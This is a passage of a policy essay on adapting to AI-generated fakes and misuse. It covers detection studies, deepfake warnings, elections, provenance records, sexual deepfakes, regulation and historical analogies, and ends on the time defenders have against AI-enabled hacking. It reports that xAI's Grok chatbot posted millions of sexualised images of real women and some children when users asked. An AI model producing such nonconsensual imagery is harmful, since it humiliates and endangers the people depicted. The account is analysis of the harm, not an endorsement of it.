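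In a second experiment, 659 people had to mark where each photograph was most likely to have been altered, even if they thought it was genuine. They identified 65% of the altered pictures but accepted only 58% of the originals, and their overall accuracy was 62%. The two experiments used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but the result looks more like learned distrust than discernment. One result from the first experiment favours Westling. Participants who believed that more than 70% of the photographs they see are altered were slightly better at telling altered pictures from originals, and did not reject more originals. Nightingale and colleagues found this surprising and wanted it replicated before drawing strong conclusions.

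People's accuracy at identifying AI-generated material varies widely between studies. *As good as chance*, which pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants, reports an average accuracy of 55.5% across sound, images, text and video, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures and found 54% accuracy. But participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) were right about three times in four. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85% accuracy among 1,664 adults who judged portraits made by ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. By contrast, participants in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* judged 80% of ChatGPT's faces to be real, but only 62% of the real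 photographs.

Much of this spread comes from which pictures the researchers chose. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Nearly everyone catches an image with an obvious flaw, but a real photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real. This weakens the hope that bad fakes will educate the public, since they only teach people to catch fakes with similar flaws. In an experiment in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, training on typical flaws raised accuracy from 48% to 59%.

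Newer video generators leave fewer flaws to find. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent systems to generate 2,420 videos of a single person speaking, and tested viewers on silent five-second clips. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones. On two collections of older kinds of deepfake, they identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes and did about as well on the real videos.

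Viewers who detected 52.6% of the new fakes were doing better than guessing, because guessers would also have called about half of the real videos fake, and these viewers did so only 24% of the time. By the formula for sensitivity given earlier, their d′ was about 0.8 for the new videos. For the older ones it was between 1.2 and 1.4, assuming they again recognised 76% of the real clips. They could still tell real videos from fakes to some extent, but their sensitivity was around 40% lower for the new ones. They might have done better or worse with sound. In a smaller test, reported in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people identified 79% of the clips made by animating a still image but only 43% of those made from a written description. They also often mistook genuine nature footage for AI.

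| Material | Fakes identified | Real items recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs, first experiment | 60% | 72% | Nightingale and colleagues |
| AI images of people | 76% | 74% | *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* |
| Faces made by ChatGPT | 20% | 62% | *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* |
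| Videos made from written descriptions | 43% | 64% | Sarfraz and colleagues |
| Videos of people speaking | 53% | 76% | Shykula and colleagues |

Experience may still help people detect fakes. Kim and Kim found that people who reported more exposure to AI were more accurate. They may have learned from that exposure, or people who are already good at detecting fakes may use AI more. In a follow-up, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the public is adapting. They also report that accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the people fraudsters prefer to target remain easy to fool.

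Software does not yet reliably distinguish fake images and videos from real ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on the same portraits, ahead of young adults. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but rejected 23% of the real photographs, so a machine's threshold for calling an image fake can also be badly placed. Shykula and colleagues tested nine specialised deepfake detectors on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of real from fake. The detectors scored between 44 and 70 on the new videos, down from between 76 and 94 on an older collection.

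### When people know that the picture is fake

The argument from Photoshop also depends on fakes losing their power once people recognise them. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italians either original or doctored photographs of two protests. Those who saw a doctored picture of a 2003 march in Rome remembered it as more violent, with more damage and injuries, and said they were less inclined to join future protests. Sacchi and colleagues thought the pictures had this effect because they looked authentic.

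Nash tested that explanation in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. He showed 203 British adults a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Some saw the original, some saw a version with added protesters and riot police, and some saw the doctored version with a note in the corner saying somebody had "Photoshopped" it. The doctored picture changed the answers to three of nine questions, including one about how many spectators were protesters, and the note made no detectable difference. Nash got similar results with a badly doctored picture of the 2011 royal wedding, in which a police motorcycle had no front wheel. The effects were small. He suggests that a picture makes an event feel familiar or easy to imagine whether or not people trust it.

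Recent experiments with deepfakes found larger effects. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which an invented local official admits to taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty because of it, compared with 47.1% of those who had just read that the video was a deepfake. In a comparison group that heard noise over the incriminating words, 10.4% judged him guilty on the basis of the video. The warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect.

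Some participants may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 participants still used the confession to conclude that the official was guilty. In a third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seems to confess to eating meat, half of those who believed the warning did the same.

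Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise a less worrying explanation. The official, the bribe and the video were all fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story and judged the official guilty within it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 British participants a fuller case. They read several statements about a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness blaming a politician. A warning again reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. But this case was also fictional, and participants were warned only that the content was "likely" to be false, so they could reasonably have kept some suspicion of the politician.

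Such effects may not last. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling still faded within a week. That is reassuring if a fake is released months before an election, but much less so if it is released the day before.

### Elections

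Many commentators expected a flood of deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 cases that *WIRED* had catalogued from that year's elections around the world. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections.

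These counts are better evidence that few fakes became prominent than that few existed, because somebody had to notice a fake and report it before anyone could count it. Convincing fakes are less likely to be counted than crude ones, and fakes that circulate by phone or in private groups may never be counted. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Researchers watching only public posts would have missed the calls unless a recipient complained.

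A fake may be far more persuasive in a laboratory than in a presidential election. The participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments knew nothing about the official except what they had just seen, but most voters already have firm views about a leading candidate. A fake may therefore be more dangerous to an unknown candidate for a local council. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes that much of the literature on harm is speculation. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election, but such an effect would be hard to detect because many things move votes at once and researchers can't rerun the election without the fake.

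Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the result. Slovak law restricts campaign coverage just before polling, which left little time for rebuttal. The leader's party finished second, and nobody knows whether the recording lost it any votes.

The 2024 counts don't show what happened in the American midterms of November 2026 either. By then anyone could use the generators that Shykula and colleagues tested, whose output is considerably harder to detect than older deepfakes. If the same number of fakes had reached voters in both years, fact-checkers would probably have caught fewer of them in 2026, so a low count that year would be weaker evidence that few fakes had circulated than it was in 2024.

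### What did the protecting

The most likely reason Photoshop did less damage than *Newsweek* feared is that people got most of their news pictures from organisations that checked them. Readers' own doubt can't explain it if people are poor at spotting altered photographs and known fakes keep some of their influence. A picture editor can ask who took a photograph, request the original file, compare it with other pictures of the same event and refuse to print it if the answers are inconsistent. A mistake can damage the organisation's reputation, which gives it a reason to check.

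Even professionals need more than their own eyes to detect altered photographs. In 2015 the World Press Photo contest disqualified 22 entrants, including an overall prize winner, for manipulating their pictures. According to Nightingale and colleagues, the organisers then wrote a new code of ethics and introduced a computerised check for entries that came close to winning. They also cite a survey in which a quarter of photojournalists admitted altering the content of photographs at least sometimes. The rules have never worked perfectly, but they give photographers a reason not to manipulate pictures and grounds to object when others do.

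Corroboration works best when the subject is famous or the event had many witnesses. In March 2022 a deepfake appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender. The fake was poor, but Zelensky could also respond himself, and the world's press was there to report his response. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a February 2026 fact-check in which Reuters found that a picture that seemed to show Jeffrey Epstein by a pool with prominent people was AI-generated. Volunteers can also help. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious material together, and suggests that such groups may succeed where individuals fail, at least for now.

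A private person has much less of this protection. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist remarks. The principal received threats and stayed away from work. It took until April for police to conclude that the recording was fake and charge a colleague with making it. The principal had no other recording of the supposed conversation to contradict the fake, and no press office. Doubt can also fail to prevent harm. The victim of a sexual deepfake may suffer even if every viewer knows it is false. In video-call fraud, the victim has to decide what to do before anyone else can check.

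Fakes are also much cheaper to make than to investigate. Shykula and colleagues used about 440 hours of processor time to make 1,626 videos with open models. If renting a processor costs $3 an hour, that is about 80 cents a video, less than a fact-checker earns in a few minutes. They did not use the commercial systems to generate official statements, because the platform's terms restricted it. That rule is a form of prevention, but the open models still produced the same scenes.

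Relying on publishers' reputations handles this imbalance better than fact-checking does. A newspaper has to check only the pictures it wants to print, and readers who believe only what a few careful publishers vouch for can ignore the rest, however much of it there is. But they will also ignore a genuine recording from an unknown witness until a publisher has time to check it, and many people now get their pictures from feeds that no editor has seen.

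### Records attached to the picture

Provenance records are meant to attach some of this evidence to the picture. The main standard is Content Credentials, whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a short code from the image data, so any change to the image would produce a different code. It then signs the code and details such as the time, using a private key like the one in a passkey. If the photographer later crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a signed note of the change. Anyone who receives the file can check the signatures and see its history.

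Like a passkey, this method does not depend on how convincing a fake looks. However, a valid record shows only where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen displaying a deepfake. As long as most genuine pictures have no record, a missing one does not prove that a picture is fake.

Another approach is to label AI-generated material. The European Union's AI Act requires those who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it, and YouTube has announced that it will detect and label AI videos automatically. But disclosure depends on the maker's honesty, automatic detection has the weaknesses described above, and Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a label removes only part of a fake's influence.

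Adoption of provenance records is growing but patchy. Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching them to every photograph taken with their own camera app. But when the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight large social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. For now, the records are most useful to people who receive the original file, such as a picture editor dealing directly with a photographer. Someone who sees the same picture in a feed usually has to rely on whoever posted it.

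## Harms that continued after the public understood them

Labelling a picture as fake reduces its harm only as far as the harm depends on someone believing the picture is real. Some harms do not depend on belief, and others continued for decades even though most people knew about them. For each harm, it helps to ask whether a well-informed person could have avoided it alone.

### Sexual deepfakes

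A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene that never took place. "Nudify" tools can make one from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person. Even if everyone who sees the picture knows it is fake, it can humiliate the person in it, and a blackmailer can use it.

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults how wrong they found various deepfakes. Labelling a non-sexual deepfake as fictional made respondents think it much less wrongful, but labelling a pornographic one did not. In a follow-up, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. These findings are onlookers' moral judgements and do not measure what victims suffer.

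Some children want sexual images of themselves taken offline even when they believe the images are fake. In Britain, under-18s can ask for this through Report Remove, a service run by the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. Since 2025, children have been able to say that they think an image is faked. According to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the service received 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. A child-safety specialist quoted by the charity said that those who contact Childline are often frightened and ashamed. The figures don't show how many other children saw a fake of themselves and were not troubled by it.

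Sexual images may lose some of their power once anyone can fake them, because disbelief removes part of the harm. A teacher whose employer accepts that a picture is fake may keep their job, and the victim of a real leak could pass it off as a deepfake. But the humiliation and the threats can continue even when people don't believe the picture. Attitudes could still change. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, expects people to shun users of nudify apps more as social norms catch up. That would help by discouraging people from making the pictures, not by making viewers doubt them.

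UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that in one year people turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. The estimate comes from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some countries the rate was one child in 25, or about 40 children in the sample, so national figures are rough. The count also leaves out children who never found out about the pictures.

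AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is illegal throughout Britain, is also increasing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Within that total, the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. Analysts can count only what they find, so better searching may explain some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain the jump in videos.

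### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

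They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that just over 3 million were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. The group's estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate measures how many of the people shown had consented.

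Nudify tools had existed for years, but people had to look for them. On X, a user could get a nudified image by replying to somebody's photograph. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because videos take more work than still pictures, but the difference in scale is very large.

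Knowing all this would not have protected the women in the pictures. Conger and colleagues quote one who told Grok to delete an image and never make another, but her request could not stop strangers from asking again or using a different tool. She could have taken every photograph of herself off the internet, but friends, schools and employers would still have had pictures of her, and a musician or shop owner who did this might lose customers.

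The company that ran the tool could do much more, and it prevented some of the harm by restricting the tool. On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The account then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could also still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website.

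### Laws against sexual deepfakes

American federal law deals with these images mainly after they appear. The Take It Down Act of 19 May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. Almost every state already had criminal rules on deepfakes, according to *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

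Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Platforms face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The procedure leaves much of the work to the victim. According to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), someone whose request has gone unanswered for 48 hours can report the platform to the agency. But the victim must first find the image, and in early January, Grok was posting nearly a million images of all kinds every 48 hours. Someone can also use a nudify tool to make a new picture, which the duty to remove identical copies does not cover.

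It is too early to know whether the Act has reduced the harm. Its criminal ban had been in force for seven months when the Grok episode began, but many of those pictures showed people in swimwear and may not have counted as intimate images under the Act. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized several sites that published forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Mr. Deepfakes had shut down the year before, blaming the loss of a service provider, much as some spam sellers closed when they lost their banks. These seizures and closures show that enforcement is possible, but not that fewer people became victims.

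British law puts more of the duty on platforms to act before a victim complains. In September, Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. Enforcement has not kept up with the harm. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and was still open in mid-October, when the regulator began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

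Minnesota chose prevention and banned nudification technology itself, and xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick condemns the apps but thinks the ban is so broad that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting models because a model cannot distinguish a marketer's email from a criminal's. Their objection has less force here because the purpose of a request to undress a stranger in a photograph is clear, although a clothes shop may have a good reason to show customers themselves in swimwear. Open-weight models are a bigger obstacle to prevention because no company can withdraw them, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that people have already used them to make sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse.

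### Retouched bodies

People who cite Photoshop as an example of successful adaptation usually have news photographs in mind. Magazines and advertisers also used it to slim waists and smooth skin, and viewers who know this may still compare themselves with the altered images. This harm is milder than that of a sexual deepfake, but both can occur even when viewers know the image is fake.

Several governments have tried requiring labels on retouched images. Israel passed a law in 2012 that requires them and also bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, as *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* describes. France has required the words "retouched photograph" on commercial images in which bodies have been altered since October 2017.

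Trials have found little evidence that the labels work. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements with a general warning, a warning that named the altered body parts, or no warning. The women noticed the warnings. The time they spent looking at each part of the body did not differ between groups, but the recordings suggested that the specific warnings drew women's eyes to the parts they named. In related experiments that Tiggemann and others published the same year, women felt worse about their bodies after seeing the advertisements, with or without a label. Specific labels increased dissatisfaction among women who habitually compared their appearance with other people's. When Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers pooled the experiments on such labels in 2020, they found no overall benefit for body image.

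Teaching seems to do slightly better. *Altered Images*, a review of this research, cites a meta-analysis of school programmes on body image. The effective programmes included lessons on how the media manipulate pictures, but their effects were small and did not always last. A label may fail because it corrects a belief about one picture, while the viewer's idea of how a body should look comes from thousands. The part of Israel's law that bans very thin models instead changes what viewers see.

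### Smoking

Smoking is a better test of what information can do, because smokers can avoid most of the harm by quitting. In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Of the 649 men with lung cancer in Doll and Hill's study, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The Royal College of Physicians in London accepted in 1962 that smoking causes the disease, and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964. In the meantime, tobacco companies paid for a long campaign to make the evidence look doubtful.

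The public came to believe doctors' warnings about smoking well before most smokers stopped. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. But the share of American adults who smoked fell only from 42% in 1965 to 37% in 1974. It then fell to about 25% in 1990 and 11% in 2023. More than four-fifths of the decline since 1965 therefore came after 1974, years after most Americans had accepted the danger.

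Information still seems to have helped reduce smoking. In 1977 the economist Kenneth Warner estimated that the Surgeon General's report reduced the number of cigarettes smoked per adult by only 4% to 5%, and only briefly. But he also estimated that Americans would have smoked 20% to 30% more in 1975 without the years of publicity and accompanying policies that followed the report.

Taxes and bans also reduced smoking. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes typically reduces consumption by about 4%, and by more among the young. In 2002, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz pooled 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that, under a complete ban, the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower and the remaining smokers had 3.1 fewer cigarettes a day. Staff at workplaces that adopted bans early may already have been keen to quit, which would exaggerate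 the effect.

These effects can't simply be added together, because the studies cover different periods and the measures reinforced one another. Information about the harms of smoking also made the other measures possible, since voters who thought cigarettes were harmless were unlikely to accept high taxes on them. This political effect may have been larger than the information's direct effect on smokers.

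Addiction explains much of the delay. In 2015, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 68% of adult smokers wanted to stop and 55% had tried in the past year, but only about 7% had recently succeeded. Most had started as teenagers. A well-informed person could have avoided the harm by never starting, but many smokers took the warning seriously only after quitting had become very difficult. (Emotional dependence on a chatbot could raise a similar problem.) A waiter in a smoky restaurant could escape other people's smoke only by finding another job, so smoking bans protected bystanders in a way that warning them could not.

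### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales the next year while the Surgeon General held a conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that exhaust would poison city streets so gradually that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. A government committee examined 252 men, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926.

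Experts at that point knew that large doses of lead killed, but good evidence that small doses harm children's intelligence came only in the 1970s. The United States began limiting lead in petrol that decade, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. In 1985 the government ordered a cut of about 90%, and the final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, more than seventy years after the conference. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

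American health surveys show how quickly people's exposure then fell:

| Survey years | Average lead in the blood of children aged 1 to 5 (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | 15.0 |
| 1988–1991 | 3.6 |
| 1999–2000 | 2.2 |
| 2011–2016 | 0.8 |

People also took in lead from food cans and house paint. Manufacturers stopped using lead solder in the cans, and the government banned lead in house paint in 1978. But the population's average blood lead level fell by 37% between early 1976 and early 1980, closely following the decline in refiners' use of lead in petrol.

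Parents could not have achieved this by being careful. In a city with a million cars, a driver who switched to unleaded petrol removed about a millionth of the traffic's lead from the air their own children breathed. Leaded petrol was also cheaper, and in the early 1980s more than one in ten American drivers whose cars needed unleaded fuel were using leaded instead. Each driver kept all of the saving but breathed only a tiny share of the lead they added, so better information gave people little reason to change. The harm ended through prevention, when governments stopped refiners from selling leaded petrol.

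### Pedestrian deaths

Bernardi and colleagues give the fall in British pedestrian casualties as an example of adaptation. Vehicles killed more than 3,000 pedestrians in Great Britain in 1966 and about 400 in 2023, although traffic had grown several times over. It is less clear how much of the fall is due to people learning to be careful.

Part of the national decline is due to slower cars. Chris Grundy and colleagues studied London's 20-mile-an-hour zones, which use speed humps and narrowed roads as well as signs, over the twenty years to 2006. The zones reduced casualties by about 42% beyond the general downward trend, without anyone training pedestrians there to cross more carefully. The study does not show how much of the national decline came from lower speeds. Better emergency medicine and less walking also contributed.

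Caution greatly reduced children's freedom, a loss that casualty figures leave out. Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg found that 80% of English children aged seven and eight went to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9% did in 1990. Parents had many reasons, and traffic was a leading one. Child deaths can fall because parents keep children indoors, so a fall does not by itself show that the streets became safer.

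Deaths from a danger can rise even when the public has long understood it. In the United States, vehicles killed 4,109 pedestrians in 2009 and 7,522 in 2022. Researchers point to taller and heavier vehicles, wide, fast roads through built-up areas, and drivers distracted by phones, though they disagree about how much each contributed.

The British record is still a success for planned adaptation, but it gives much less support to anyone who expects people to adjust unprompted.

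### Whether one person can avoid the harm

Asking whether an informed person could avoid a harm alone is useful only if the answer includes what that person would have to give up. A woman could avoid most sexual deepfakes by never appearing in a photograph, and parents could protect a child from traffic by never letting the child outside. People who take such measures are still harmed, but in a way that the statistics do not record. People also need the information while they can still use it, and many smokers received it too late.

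When people can easily avoid a harm, as with a spam offer, public awareness can reduce it considerably, but the harm may still persist, as phishing has. When people cannot avoid a harm alone, somebody else has to act, but that need not mean banning the technology. British towns, for example, could keep cars and build speed humps. No comparable measure could have protected people from leaded petrol exhaust, and governments had only a limited number of refineries to regulate. For sexual deepfakes, a large service such as Grok resembles a refinery because one company can change what millions of users are able to do. Open-weight image models have no such central point of control, because every copy works separately.

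Long before governments can measure the damage, they can ask whether people will be able to avoid it. In 1925 nobody knew how much lead city children would absorb from exhaust or what it would do to them, but it was already clear that the children couldn't avoid breathing the same air as everyone else.

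## Whether defences can be ready in time: hacking and biological weapons

Planned defences take time to build, and a dangerous capability may spread before they are ready. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist and former OpenAI board member, centred her argument against nonproliferation on this timing problem. She accepted most of what Hendrycks and colleagues say about the danger: AI may soon make it much easier to attack power grids or produce biological weapons, somebody will try, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she thought that trying to keep such AI from most people indefinitely would fail and would also restrict people's freedom.

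### A given capability keeps getting cheaper

Toner starts from two trends that are easy to confuse. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular earlier model falls quickly. Regulators who target only the best models therefore have just a few companies to watch. But a model that can help a novice attack a power grid is still dangerous after better models appear, so preventing misuse requires controlling every model above a fixed level of capability.

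Suppose reaching this level costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After three years it is $3.7 million, and after five about $400,000. Authorities who began by watching a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands of firms and universities, and some private individuals. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first guard the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nonproliferation would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

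Some people reply that defenders will always have newer AI than attackers. Toner thinks this helps somewhat, but only as part of a larger effort. A better model can write a fix for a software flaw, but it can't install it in a hospital that has nobody free to test it.

### How long a buffer lasts

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Let F be the time between a clear forecast and the first model with the capability, and L the time between that first model and wide availability. If it takes a time D, counted from the forecast, to put defences in place, they will be ready only if

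D < F + L

Developers can increase L by keeping a new model private for a while, and Toner supports limited delays. Better forecasting increases F. Her example is experiments in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with the steps towards a biological weapon. By 2025 she thought the forecast was already clear for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, so F had already begun. But a government that ignores the forecast until the capability appears has only L left to prepare.

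In 2025 Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip "only a couple of years" later. She estimated that developers release open equivalents of the best models months or years after the originals. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan estimated a delay of a few months at most in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their estimate is lower partly because it counts models that companies sell over the internet as well as open-weight ones.

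Later measurements mostly put open-weight models three to seven months behind proprietary ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates the lag at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best proprietary scores by 93 days and Amazon Ergo by 177.

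Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on the research group Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

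These estimates are shorter than Toner's "couple of years" partly because hers covers the time until a model can run on a laptop, whereas the largest open-weight models need expensive server chips. But a criminal can rent such chips, so the shorter estimates are safer to plan with. The real lag could also be longer than the scores suggest if developers tune open models to popular tests, or if a company keeps its best model private for months before anyone can measure it.

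A defender who waits for a capability to appear should therefore expect to have about half a year to prepare. A defence that takes three years to build will be ready in time only if someone starts building it two and a half years before the capability appears. Toner warns that several new threats might arrive at once, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control.

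### Why software defenders can gain from a published flaw

The time D depends on how easily defenders can spread a remedy once they have one. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made this point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on when publishing research helps people prevent harm more than cause it. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have found the same thing anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It also depends on whether defenders have the resources to look for a remedy, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to distribute.

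Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days, and the maker can offer the fix to every user over the internet. This is why security researchers usually publish flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against adopting this practice without checking that the same conditions hold, because there may be no equivalent of an update to protect people from a new way to deceive or infect them.

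Kapoor and Narayanan use the record of earlier bug-finding tools to argue that AI bug-finders need no extraordinary restrictions. Fuzzers feed a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead to each part of the program. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone, including attackers, could download them. But defenders knew their own systems better and paid for much of the tools' development, and the tools became a standard part of defence.

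A small model can show what this argument needs. Suppose attackers and defenders use equally good tools, each of which finds any given flaw with probability q. Defenders fix every flaw they find, but the repair reaches only a share f of the machines. If the two sides' discoveries are independent, the chance that attackers can use a given flaw on a given machine is

q × (1 − q × f)

| Chance that a tool finds a flaw (q) | Risk if repairs reach every machine | Risk if repairs reach 60% of machines |
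|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 90% | 9% | 41% |
| 100% | 0% | 40% |

When repairs reach every machine, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later, because defenders eventually find every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe described this pattern in 2019. But if 40% of machines never get the repair, excellent tools leave the public in more danger than mediocre ones. The model underestimates defenders in one respect, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws and defenders can often search first.

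Hospitals and schools are in the position described in the right-hand column. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry spread through computers that still lacked the fix. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Hospitals may delay updates because a scanner depends on an old version of Windows, and staff cannot switch it off in the middle of a clinic to see whether an update works. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with attacks ever since. An extra six months is unlikely to solve such a long-standing problem.

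AI may also be a bigger advance than the older tools were. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

### What Glasswing's head start achieved

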